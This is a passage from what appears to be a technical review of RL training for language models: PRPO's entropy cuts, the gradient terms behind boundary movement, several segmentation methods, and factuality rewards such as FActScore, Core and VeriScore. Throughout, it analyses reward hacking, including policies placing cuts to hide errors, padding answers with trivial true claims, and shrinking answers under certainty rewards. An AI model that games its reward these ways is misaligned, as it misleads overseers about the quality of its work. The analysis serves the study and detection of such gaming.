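It is also unclear when in training the two low scores were measured, because the paper gives no stopping points for equal or random cuts. The main runs stopped early, GRPO after 2 epochs (passes through the training problems) and PRPO after 8. In another comparison, the results table lists a version of PRPO at 64.0%, the score it reached before falling to nearly zero from the sixth epoch. If the 2.4% for random cuts is also a peak, that run must have failed almost immediately. If it is the final score, the peak could have been much higher.

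The experiment is good evidence that training with this PRM is very sensitive to the cuts, but it doesn't show that the policy moved them. With random cuts the policy had no control over the boundaries, and with equal segments it could affect them only through the answer's length. The runs that gave the policy the least opportunity to game the boundaries had the worst accuracy. Accuracy on MATH also doesn't depend on the cuts, so the policy did solve 64.4% of the problems.

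### Mixed segments or broken sentences

Ding and colleagues suggest that equal and random segments fail because they mix correct and incorrect work. A high score for such a segment reinforces its mistakes, and a low score penalizes its correct work.

This could explain why random cuts did worse than equal ones. When an answer is cut into six equal segments, the segment containing a mistake covers a sixth of the answer. Five random cuts also make six segments, but the one containing the mistake covers about two sevenths of the answer on average, because a mistake is more likely to fall in a long segment than a short one. In a 200-token answer, that is roughly 57 tokens instead of 33.

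But mixing probably isn't the whole explanation. Guo and colleagues trained another 1.5-billion-parameter model on segments with fixed numbers of tokens, which also mix good and bad work. It scored 73.6% on MATH-500 with a 2,000-token limit, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. Their method credits a segment with the change in a Monte Carlo estimate of the policy's success, which works even when a boundary falls in the middle of a sentence. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) describes a later method that cuts by entropy, as PRPO does, but scores each segment by the change in the model's confidence, so it doesn't need a PRM to evaluate fragments either.

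PRPO's grading task is harder because random or equal cuts can fall inside a formula or a number, while its grader was trained on steps that end at blank lines. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes that training. Zheng and colleagues point out that PRMs sometimes penalize valid work because a cut falls at an awkward place. If most fragments scored below 0.5, the process term would lower the probability of nearly every token, including those in correct work. That would explain a fall to 2.4% better than a mixture of undeserved rewards and penalties would.

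Similarly, when Ding and colleagues trained a 7B model on PRM scores alone, its answers shrank to short, meaningless strings. They attribute this to low scores early in an answer, which make the policy less likely to reach the better parts that follow.

Scoring entirely correct solutions with all three kinds of cut could separate the explanations. These solutions contain no mistakes, so any drop in the scores would have to come from awkward cuts.

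### A 200-token answer with one error

Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, 20 of which form an error, and the PRM scores every segment either 0.9 or 0.1. The table leaves out the outcome term.

| How the segments treat the error | Tokens at 0.9 | Tokens at 0.1 | Mean token advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error has a segment to itself | 180 | 20 | +1.11 |
| Six equal segments, error inside one | 167 | 33 | +0.93 |
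| Six equal segments, error across two | 133 | 67 | +0.46 |
| The error spoils a 100-token segment | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The PRM overlooks the error in a long segment | 200 | 0 | +1.38 |

The first result is $(180 - 20)/200 \times 1.38$, and the others are calculated the same way. Accurate cuts give a high result, but the highest comes from a segment long enough to hide the mistake. The 20 wrong tokens then also get +1.38 each, so training makes the error more likely.

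Under PRPO, a policy gains nothing by splitting correct work into more segments. Every token carries its segment's score, so a longer segment counts for more, and 180 correct tokens contribute the same amount whether they form one segment or five. ScalePRM's step inflation therefore wouldn't raise the reward. The cuts matter only because they determine which text shares a score with the error and whether the PRM detects the error.

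This PRM could plausibly overlook errors. Zhang and colleagues found that it located the first mistake in 68.0% of flawed solutions on the MATH portion of ProcessBench and in 55.2% on Omni-MATH, a harder set. Some of the failures were cases where it flagged the wrong step, so it misses errors completely less often than these figures suggest. But those solutions were divided into ordinary steps, and nobody has published its error rate on segments cut at entropy peaks. As with ScalePRM's long answers, an overlooked error is boundary gaming only if the cuts caused the PRM to overlook it.

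The example also assumes that correct-looking work after the error scores 0.9. Zhang and colleagues removed all steps after the first mistake from their training data, so the PRM's scores for such text are hard to predict. If the error occupies tokens 101 to 120 and everything after it also scores 0.1, isolating the error gives a mean of 0 instead of +1.11.

Entropy peaks may not isolate errors well either. *ACPO* (2026) compared correct and incorrect answers to the same competition problems and marked the first real mistake in each incorrect one. Entropy was similar before that point but higher in the incorrect answers afterwards, so the five highest peaks could all come after the mistake. If the first cut in the 200-token answer comes at token 125, the error shares a segment with 100 tokens of correct work. If the PRM gives that segment 0.1 and the rest 0.9, the mean is −0.35. A policy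 whose peaks came slightly earlier would score much higher with the same text.

### What the design prevents

The limit of five cuts prevents a policy from writing more and more steps, as one did under ScalePRM. But it is only an upper limit, so a policy whose uncertainty peaks cluster together will have fewer, longer segments, where errors are easiest to overlook. Longer answers also have longer segments, since even a 1,000-token answer has at most six. The length penalty limits this. As printed, it jumps from 0 to about 1 when an answer passes 1,024 tokens.

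The ten-token gap keeps the policy from isolating a single bad token or surrounding one good phrase with cuts, but a 20-token error can still have its own segment. The gap sets no upper limit on segment length, and it doesn't apply to the last segment, which can be as short as one token if a peak falls at the end.

The fixed constants in the formula for $z$ don't depend on how an answer is divided, so they avoid the per-step penalty that arose under ScalePRM's Global Step-Reward. When Ding and colleagues replaced them with the mean and standard deviation of the current scores, accuracy rose at first and later collapsed from 64.0%. They attribute the collapse to adequate segments receiving extremely low advantages because they scored slightly below the others.

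The outcome term only partly protects accuracy. If $c$ of the eight answers are correct and none exceeds the length limit, a wrong answer has $\beta = -c/4$. A wrong answer whose error the PRM overlooked then gets a mean advantage of $1.38 - c/4$. Training therefore discourages that answer when six of the eight are correct (−0.12) but reinforces it when five are (+0.13). If all eight are wrong, $\beta$ is zero and the segment scores are the only signal.

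The outcome term also doesn't remove the benefit of better cuts when two answers have the same result. Two wrong answers in a group have the same $\beta$, so one whose error is overlooked still earns 1.38 more per token than one whose error spoils half the answer, however many of the other answers are correct. A correct answer's $\beta$ is always 2 higher than a wrong one's, but the segment scores can outweigh this difference. For example, a wrong answer that scores 0.9 throughout beats a correct answer that scores 0.1 throughout by 0.77.

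Ding and colleagues' best result with the 1.5B model, 66.0%, came from a version that also adds the average PRM score to the outcome reward. If that average uses the same segments, the outcome term also depends on where the cuts fall.

### The evidence that peaks persist

Ding and colleagues anticipate the objection that entropy could fall during training and blur the peaks where they cut. In response, they cite Wang and colleagues, who found that high-entropy positions generally became more uncertain during training while the rest changed little. This would make the peaks clearer over time and the cuts more reliable.

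Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and had the finished model answer problems from six benchmarks. They then used the untrained model, the finished model and several versions in between to compute the entropy at every position in these answers. The untrained and finished models shared 86.67% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy. Most of the drop in overlap came between steps 112 and 160 (5.7 points) and between steps 800 and 864 (5.6 points).

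Other experiments in the same work suggest that these positions matter for reasoning. A 32B model trained only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy scored 63.5% on the 2024 AIME and 56.7% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 55.8% and 45.6% when trained on all tokens. The gains were smaller for a 14B model and close to zero for an 8B one. Training only on the other four fifths worked much worse. These results give some reason to cut at high-entropy positions, but they also mean that the most useful learning happens at the positions that set PRPO's boundaries. Verma (2026) makes a stronger claim with the chapter title "RL Edits Only Fork Tokens" in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs.

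The 86.67% overlap is much weaker evidence for PRPO than it looks, because PRPO uses far fewer positions than the overlap measures. The top fifth of a 500-token answer is 100 positions, and PRPO cuts at no more than five of them. The five highest peaks could all drop to around 50th place, replaced by others from the top 100, and the overlap would still be 100%.

The cuts can also move while average entropy rises. Suppose an answer has five entropy peaks at 2.0 and five at 1.8, all far apart. If the higher peaks fall to 1.9 and the lower ones rise to 2.1, the average goes up by 0.1 and every cut moves. Shifts like this could favor certain segments without showing up in averages over many answers.

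Wang and colleagues also kept the text fixed so they could compare versions of the model on the same answers. During PRPO training, the policy can also change its wording, which changes where it is uncertain. Wang and colleagues rewarded only final answers during training, so moving the peaks did not itself earn any reward. Their results show roughly how much peaks move without the incentive that PRPO adds.

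The result may also not carry over to PRPO because DAPO includes a change, called clip-higher, that PRPO may not use. Clip-higher gives unlikely tokens more room to gain probability, and Wang and colleagues credit it with raising entropy at uncertain positions. Ding and colleagues list a single clip ratio of 0.2 and don't mention clip-higher. In *HTPO* (2026), entropy collapsed under GRPO and rose under DAPO. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports a rapid collapse under GRPO with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the two models that Ding and colleagues trained. A collapse wouldn't necessarily move the cuts, because PRPO ranks positions by entropy and the ranking stays the same if all entropies fall by the same proportion. But once most entropies are close to zero, small changes may reorder them.

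Some peaks could also move without any change to the mathematics. An even choice among five interchangeable words, such as "so" and "thus", has an entropy of $\ln 5$, or 1.61. An even choice between two different solution methods has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so PRPO would rank the choice of wording higher. *RREDCoT* (2026) calls this the "trap of synonyms" and avoids it by splitting at markers such as line breaks, then merging neighbouring pieces with low entropy. The trap may be common. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most words used to plan the next stage of an answer have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used for planning. Most of the rest reflect variation in phrasing.

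A frozen copy of the untrained policy would allow a direct test. An experimenter could take answers from several points in training, cut each one at the current policy's entropy peaks and again at the frozen copy's, and score both sets of segments with the same PRM. If the current policy's cuts scored higher on the same text, and the gap grew during training, the peaks would be moving to places that raise the reward. Training a second policy with the frozen copy's cuts throughout would show whether that movement helped or harmed accuracy. The second policy could still game its reward, though, by learning to write text that makes the frozen copy uncertain at convenient points.

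## Whether training can move the entropy that sets the boundaries

Every update changes how certain a policy is about its next token, so credit boundaries that depend on entropy will move during training. Treating the entropy as a constant in the training code doesn't prevent this. Most experiments track only average entropy and accuracy, which makes it harder to establish whether the boundaries move to places that earn more reward.

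A boundary can move in two ways. The policy can write different text that makes the next token easier or harder to predict. Training can also change the weights so that the policy is more or less certain after the same text. For example, a policy may be uncertain after "The remaining side is" because several expressions could follow. It could write "By Pythagoras, the remaining side is" instead, or training could make it more certain after the original wording.

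Let $H(y;\theta)$ be the average entropy when a model with weights $\theta$ reads the answers $y$. If training starts with answers $y_0$ and weights $\theta_0$ and ends with $y_1$ and $\theta_1$, the total change splits into a part for each route:

$$H(y_1;\theta_1)-H(y_0;\theta_0)=\underbrace{H(y_1;\theta_0)-H(y_0;\theta_0)}_{\text{different text}}+\underbrace{H(y_1;\theta_1)-H(y_1;\theta_0)}_{\text{different weights}}.$$

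An experimenter can measure the two parts separately by computing the old model's entropy on the new model's answers. The usual entropy chart shows only their total, because it measures each version of the model on its own answers.

### The two terms of the gradient

Let $b(y,\theta)$ be the boundaries that an entropy rule places in answer $y$ when the weights are $\theta$, and let $R$ be the reward for the answer divided in that way. Training tries to raise the expected reward,

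$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y,b(y,\theta))\big]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y,b(y,\theta)),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$. The weights appear twice in each product, so differentiating gives two terms. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, they are

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y,b(y,\theta))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R(y,b(y,\theta))\big].$$

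The first term makes high-reward answers more likely, including answers whose reward was high because of where their boundaries fell. The second term is the change in reward when the text stays the same but the new weights move its boundaries.

Training code usually leaves out the second term by treating the entropy as a constant, an operation called stop-gradient. With hard cuts, this omission makes almost no difference. After a tiny change in the weights, the same positions usually still have the highest entropy, so the reward doesn't change. When two positions do swap ranks, the reward jumps. Neither case provides a usable gradient. The second term matters only if the reward varies smoothly with entropy, as it does when low entropy is itself the reward.

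The first term alone can teach a policy to favor certain cuts. Suppose a policy can word the same flawed solution in two ways, and the reward is 0.9 when the entropy peaks isolate the mistake and 0.5 when they don't. GRPO makes the higher-scoring version more likely, as with the four differently divided answers earlier, even though the software never calculates how entropy depends on the weights.

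The two terms don't correspond to the two routes, because the first term also changes the weights, and making a token more likely changes the entropy at its position. But GRPO compares answers scored under the same weights, never the same text under different weights. It can therefore select favorable wording but can't directly select favorable levels of certainty. Changes in certainty on the same text should mostly be side effects, though possibly large ones. If this reasoning is right, boundary gaming through entropy should appear mainly in what the policy writes.

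### Which tokens get credit for a cut

A policy learns to place a boundary only if the reward reaches the tokens that caused that boundary. These can be any earlier tokens, because the entropy at a position depends on everything written before it. When one reward covers the whole answer, as in b1, every token gets the same advantage, including the ones that shaped the boundaries. Many irrelevant tokens get credit too, but their effects should average out over enough samples.

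PRPO mostly gives a token the score of its own segment, which makes the credit for a cut much weaker. In the earlier 200-token answer, with the mistake in tokens 101 to 120 and a PRM score of 0.1 for any segment containing it and 0.9 for the rest, the advantages without the outcome term are:

| Where a new segment starts | Tokens 1–100 | Tokens 101–120 (mistake) | Tokens 121–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
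| Nowhere | −1.38 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| At token 101 | +1.38 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| At token 121 | −1.38 | −1.38 | +1.38 |

A cut at token 101 depends on the first 100 tokens, which benefit from it, but a cut at token 121 depends on the first 120 tokens, which get −1.38 with or without it. The tokens that do benefit from the later cut come too late to have affected the entropy at token 121, although they could have moved the cut elsewhere by containing higher entropy peaks. If every token instead received the average over the answer, each would get −1.38 with no cut, 0 with a cut at token 101 and −0.28 with a cut at token 121, so both cuts would earn credit.

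PRPO should therefore push a policy more towards ending a correct segment before a mistake than towards starting a new segment after one. Ending the segment before the mistake is probably harder to learn, because the policy has to become uncertain just before it goes wrong, whereas *ACPO* found higher entropy in incorrect answers after their first mistake. This may make PRPO fairly resistant to gaming. It would be less resistant in the version that adds the average PRM score to the outcome reward, if that average uses the same segments, because the outcome term reaches every token.

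This is an inference from the formulas, but an experiment could test it by training two copies of a policy with the same PRM and the same entropy rule. Each token would receive its own segment's score in the first copy and the average score in the second. If the inference is correct, the cuts should move towards high-scoring places faster in the second copy.

### What one update does to entropy

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, work out how an update changes the entropy at the position of a single token. If the policy drew a token with probability $p$ from a distribution with entropy $H$, the change is approximately

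$$\Delta H\approx \eta A\Big[-p\,(H+\log p)+\sum_v p_v^2\,(H+\log p_v)\Big],$$

where $A$ is the token's advantage, $\eta$ is the step size and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The part before the sum depends on which token the policy drew. The sum is the same for every token at that position and is never negative. The two-token distributions used earlier to illustrate entropy give these values for the bracket:

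| Probabilities | Token drawn | Entropy change per unit of $\eta A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | The likelier one | −0.078 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | The less likely one | +0.117 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | The likelier one | −0.000014 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | The less likely one | +0.014 |

When the advantage is positive, drawing the likelier token lowers entropy and drawing the less likely one raises it. A negative advantage reverses both effects. Drawing the likelier token changes entropy over 5,000 times more at the uncertain position than at the nearly certain one. Ordinary training therefore changes entropy most at the kind of position where entropy rules place their cuts.

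Zhang, Fu and colleagues argue that falls in entropy are easier to trigger than rises, because the policy draws likely tokens more often. Falls do happen more often, but the average change in entropy is zero if the advantage doesn't depend on the token. In the first distribution, entropy falls by 0.078 60% of the time and rises by 0.117 40% of the time, so the changes cancel on average. The formula gives the same result for any distribution. For entropy to fall steadily, more likely tokens must also tend to earn higher advantages. That is plausible for a policy that is already fairly competent, but it depends on the reward.

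The derivation assumes that training can adjust each position separately. In a real network, all positions share the same weights, so an update at one position affects others. The predictions still closely matched the measured changes during training. A small fraction of the updates accounted for a large share of the total effect, so a few entropy peaks could move a lot while the average entropy hardly changed.

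When the researchers kept only the updates that raise entropy, entropy held steady or rose, but the reward suffered. When they kept only those that lower it, the reward improved early on while entropy fell rapidly. The strongest entropy-raising updates were often at words such as "and", "first" and "step", and the strongest entropy-lowering ones at words such as "find", "product" and "final". So whether entropy rises or falls depends on which tokens training reinforces, and a reward that is sensitive to where the cuts fall would influence which tokens those are.

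### Rewarding certainty directly

Training can change entropy a lot when it rewards certainty itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Lunch* by using GRPO to train three open models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on 7,500 competition problems. None of the three rewards used information about whether an answer was correct. The first was the negative of the average token entropy, the second was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the third measured how far the policy's predictions were from giving every token an equal chance. They prove that all three rewards lower entropy, although two of the proofs assume that training can adjust each position separately.

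Accuracy generally improved until about step 20 and then declined. In some runs, training collapsed and answer length dropped suddenly. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, with little improvement in reasoning. Connecting words such as "but", "wait" and "because" also became rarer. These words often occur where entropy is high, so having fewer of them would change where an entropy rule could place boundaries.

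Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, found a larger collapse in programming. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 problems, with 16 answers to each. Four of their rewards measured certainty, and for comparison they ran GRPO with test cases. They tracked trajectory entropy, which depends only on the probabilities of the tokens the policy wrote.

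| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Test cases, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Tokens per answer | About 7,300 | 731–1,049 | About 5,300 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the policy rewarded for low token entropy peaked at 16.6% at step 30, slightly above the 15.4% that GRPO reached at step 100. The scores of all four policies trained on certainty rewards then levelled off or fell, and the lowest was 9.3% by step 200.

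Jin and colleagues attribute the shortening to the reward, because shorter answers get higher certainty scores however hard the problem is. The policy clearly changed what it wrote. It probably also became more certain of the next token given the same preceding text, but average entropy can't distinguish these two changes. GRPO uses a reward only to calculate advantages, so this kind of collapse can happen without the second gradient term.

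These results show that entropy can change quickly and by a large amount, but they are weak evidence about boundary gaming. The rewards favored low entropy everywhere, and entropy fell. A policy that games its boundaries would need high entropy in some places and low entropy in others. A proportional fall wouldn't move PRPO's cuts, which depend only on entropy rank, but it could remove nearly all the cuts made by a rule that cuts wherever entropy exceeds a fixed level.

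### Where five methods get their entropy

Several training methods use entropy to decide where to cut an answer, but they take it from different models. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. Three other methods use the policy as it was when it wrote the answer: *HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026), MCPO from *Harmony in Diversity* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), and SAPO from *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026). *GEAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines the policy's entropy with a comparison between the policy and a copy of it that can see the correct answer.

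| Method | Where it cuts | What the cuts affect |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Where the frozen model's entropy exceeds 1.75 | The reward, which is a sum over segments |
| HISPO | At smoothed entropy peaks more than 64 tokens apart | How an answer's advantage is shared among its tokens |
| MCPO | At high-entropy positions, with at most 16 segments | Which pieces of text an additional loss compares |
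| SAPO | At the 30% of positions with the highest entropy | Estimates of value and advantage |
| GEAR | From a departure from the informed copy until entropy exceeds 1.5 times its level at the start | The size of each token's advantage, by up to 10% |

#### A frozen model

Using the frozen model prevents training from moving the cuts through changes to the policy's weights, since the policy's own certainty no longer affects them. Yin and colleagues chose the frozen model for convenience, so that they could divide the reward model's training data once in advance, but they also used it to divide answers while training the policy. It also keeps their fixed cutoff usable, because a collapse in the policy's entropy doesn't lower the frozen model's entropy.

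The policy can still write text that is hard for the frozen model to predict, and here the number of cuts affects the reward. The reward model learned to score answers by the average of their segment scores, but the policy trained on the sum, which can grow when text of the same length contains more segments with positive scores. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this somewhat, as does normalising the scores, which puts a typical segment near zero. Segments that are better than typical still add to the total.

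There is no obvious sign that the policy exploited this by writing more. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, its answers averaged 2,257 characters, compared with 2,164 for a policy trained with one reward per answer. Cutting at sentence ends produced longer answers, averaging 2,626 characters. But a policy could fit more segments into an answer of the same length, so length alone can't rule out gaming.

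#### Entropy recorded at generation

HISPO, MCPO and SAPO keep the boundaries fixed during the policy updates on each batch of answers. (SAPO's entropy formula uses the current policy, but its algorithm records the entropies when the policy generates the answers.) Fixing the boundaries removes the second gradient term, but both routes remain open from one batch to the next because the updated policy generates the next answers and determines their entropies.

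These three methods are better protected by the limits on what their cuts can affect. None of them scores segments separately, so a favorable cut can't raise the reward. HISPO takes the advantage that GRPO would give the whole answer and divides it among the segments, with larger shares for segments of higher average entropy. Suppose one segment has 150 tokens with an average entropy of 0.2, and another has 50 tokens with an average of 1.2. Their shares are 27% and 73%, so each token in the second segment gets about eight times as strong a push. The shares always add up to the whole advantage, apart from a small reduction for segments under 16 tokens. The policy could cut the answer differently to change which tokens a penalty falls on, but it could not escape most of the penalty.

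In SAPO, the cuts can change the strength of the update, because the final reward fades by 1% for each segment it passes on its way back through the answer. The policy can't change the number of segments by changing its entropy, since the rule always selects 30% of the positions. A 500-token answer will have about 150 segments, so the first receives about 22% of the final reward. These segments average only three or four tokens, which is very short for what Gao and colleagues call reasoning steps.

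Their results still favored entropy cuts. On Geo3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, the 7B model scored 52.75% with entropy cuts, 44.43% with cuts based on low-probability tokens, and 41.60% with cuts at line breaks. On a second test, LogicVista, cuts at numbered steps did slightly better than entropy cuts, 48.10% to 47.30%. Placement apparently matters even when no segment has its own reward, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the policy moved the cuts.

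MCPO offers some evidence that the boundaries change during training. The ratio of entropy at the cuts to the answer's average entropy rose from 3.5 early in training to 4.9 later, because the average fell faster than the entropy at the cuts. Segments also became shorter. Yu and colleagues interpret this as the segmentation following the structure of the reasoning. Because each answer has at most 16 segments, shorter answers could also have produced shorter segments.

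Gaming probably doesn't explain these changes. MCPO's additional loss compares how updates on different segments would affect each other, and the software holds the boundaries fixed while it differentiates that loss. Nothing in the update rewards the policy for writing text that the rule divides in a particular way. The changes are therefore an example of how much entropy-based segments can shift without an incentive, and PRPO's segments will probably shift somewhat too.

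#### A relative threshold

GEAR's rule depends on the ratio of two entropies, so segments would end in the same places if all entropies fell by the same proportion. The policy could still shorten a segment by being very certain at its first token, because a small rise in entropy would then end the segment. In a correct answer, if the segment began at a large departure from the informed copy, shortening it would leave fewer tokens with a reduced advantage.

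GEAR computes both the entropy and the comparison with the informed copy from the current policy, so training could shift either one from batch to batch. The possible gain is small. At the published settings, GEAR multiplies each token's advantage by a number between 0.9 and 1.1, so even the most favorable boundaries can't turn a penalty into a reward. The entropy rule seemed to improve accuracy. On mathematics problems from the same source as the training data, accuracy was 73.9% with the full method, 69.1% when entropy no longer ended the segments, and 67.6% with plain GRPO.

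### Looking for gaming in finished runs

None of these five papers tests, in its main experiments, whether cuts move to places that earn more reward. Lai-Dang and Shin say their experiments don't isolate the effect of the boundaries, and suggest comparing these boundaries with fixed or random ones. That comparison would show whether entropy cuts are useful, but detecting gaming also requires tracking the cuts throughout training.

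The method of Yin and colleagues is the most promising one to examine, because it is the only one of the five in which more cuts can raise the reward. Its model is also frozen, so any change in the number of segments per thousand tokens must come from what the policy writes. More segments alone wouldn't prove gaming, because informative text full of names and facts is also hard to predict. But if the sum of the segment scores rose during training while their average stayed the same, and answers of equal length contained more segments, the extra reward would have come from the number of cuts. The researchers have released their code and model checkpoints, so others could start by comparing the trained policies with the models from before training.

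## Factual claims and tool calls: units drawn by someone other than the policy

When factual accuracy is scored, another program usually divides the finished answer into units. When tool use is rewarded, a unit often ends only when an outside system replies. The policy can't place boundaries directly in either case, but it still affects the number of units through what it writes and when it calls a tool.

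### Ten trivial claims

*FActScore* (2023) defines a measure of factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a trusted source supports. A language model splits the answer $y$ into a set $\mathcal{A}_y$ of atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. A checker then compares each fact with a source such as Wikipedia, and the score is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported}].$$

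The measure treats every fact as equally important, as *OpenFActScore* (2025) points out. A biography with ten claims, six of them supported, scores 60%. Adding ten trivially true claims, such as "she was a person" or "she had a job", raises the score to 16/20, or 80%. Adding thirty raises it to 90%, though all four unsupported claims are still in the text. Deleting everything except one supported claim raises it to 100%. *FActScore* itself warns that a model can score higher by writing fewer facts.

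The number of claims can also depend on how the splitting model divides a sentence. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins that yields four claims, each less specific than the last: that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, that he was the Command Module Pilot, and that he was a pilot. If only the year is wrong, only the first claim is false and the sentence scores 75%. As a single claim, it would score 0. A policy could learn to write sentences that split favourably, which would be closer to pure boundary gaming than padding is, but the published training experiments don't report whether any policy did.

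### Counting only informative claims

Core, the method that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues propose, selects claims after the split and before the check. It gives claim $c_i$ the weight

$$w_i=\min_h\big[-\log P(c_i\mid h)\big],$$

where $h$ runs over a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "{topic} is a person". A model estimates how probable the claim is given each statement. A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3. Core then picks the set of claims with the largest total weight, on the condition that no claim in the set implies another. It also requires a minimum share of the set to follow from the original text, because the splitting model sometimes invents claims.

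If Core worked perfectly, it would discard the ten trivial claims, and the biography's score would return to 60%. It would keep only the most specific claim about Collins, so if the year were wrong, that sentence would score 0.

To test it, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, to write either uninformative or repetitive biographies.

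| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without Core, GPT-2 beats normal Mistral by 28 points while conveying almost nothing. In another test, the researchers made about half of the supported claims in normal answers false and then added filler sentences. With enough filler, the corrupted answers scored higher than the originals under FActScore, but never under Core.

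These models wrote filler because the researchers trained them on examples of it. The experiment therefore shows that the score is easy to inflate, but not that a policy would discover this by itself. Core also relies on models that judge probability and implication, and a policy trained against it could learn to exploit their errors.

### Training on factual precision

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with a reward based on claims. They used VeriScore, a later relative of FActScore that extracts only verifiable claims and checks them with web searches. If it finds $T$ claims and supports $F$ of them, the reward is

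$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer}].$$

The terms reward precision, detail and relevance. To score relevance, a language model compares the answer with one from the original model. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
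| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the precision and detail terms but no relevance term, the policy padded its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked it who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that few details were available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%, except when the detail term had ten times the weight.

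The detail term may not have caused all of the extra padding. At $\lambda=0.01$, going from 30 supported claims to 38 adds only about 0.002 to the reward, so some of the difference between the second and third rows could be chance.

The paper also says that training for precision alone makes answers much shorter, but the table shows more supported claims and only slightly fewer claims in total. One possible reason is the 1 in the denominator, which rewards the policy for writing more true claims. A single true claim earns 1/2, while fifty earn 50/51.

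In early runs for *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), however, a model rewarded only for avoiding unsupported sentences sharply shortened its answers within a few training steps. The researchers then gave a fixed penalty to answers that were too short to judge.

A second laboratory also found padding when training with VeriScore. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen3-8B. The share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but the win rate on AlpacaEval also fell, from 54.7% to 42.2%. They attribute the lower win rate to irrelevant facts and trivially true statements. They base this on the win rate itself and sample answers, and do not give a count of trivial claims.

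They then tried a reward that scores the whole answer instead of individual claims. A grader gives 1 if it finds no contradiction with retrieved documents and 0 otherwise, so adding trivial claims can't raise the score. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Most of the claims the policy dropped were incorrect, which is what a factuality reward should achieve.

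A whole-answer reward still favours brevity. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, a one-claim answer earns the reward 95% of the time and a ten-claim answer about 60% of the time. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model was too weak, the policy became brief and uninformative. This problem comes from leaving content out, since the reward would be the same however the answer was divided into claims.

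An attempt to reproduce the results of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, reported in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), makes the evidence for padding less certain. A run with a smaller budget achieved only about a tenth of the published gain in precision, and the number of supported claims fell. Runs with and without the relevance term differed by less than two points on long answers. A policy may need more training before it learns to pad, or padding may depend on details that the two setups didn't share.

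Another way to limit padding is to count facts from a list that the policy can't change. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines precision with recall, the share of facts on a prepared checklist that the answer covers. If the biography covers six of twelve listed facts, adding the ten trivial claims leaves its recall at 50%. But recall alone can encourage a different kind of padding. The emotion-recognition model in *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) learned to list many emotion words because each one was another chance to match the right answer and wrong guesses reduced its reward only slightly. The researchers added a penalty for long lists.

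### When a tool's reply ends a unit

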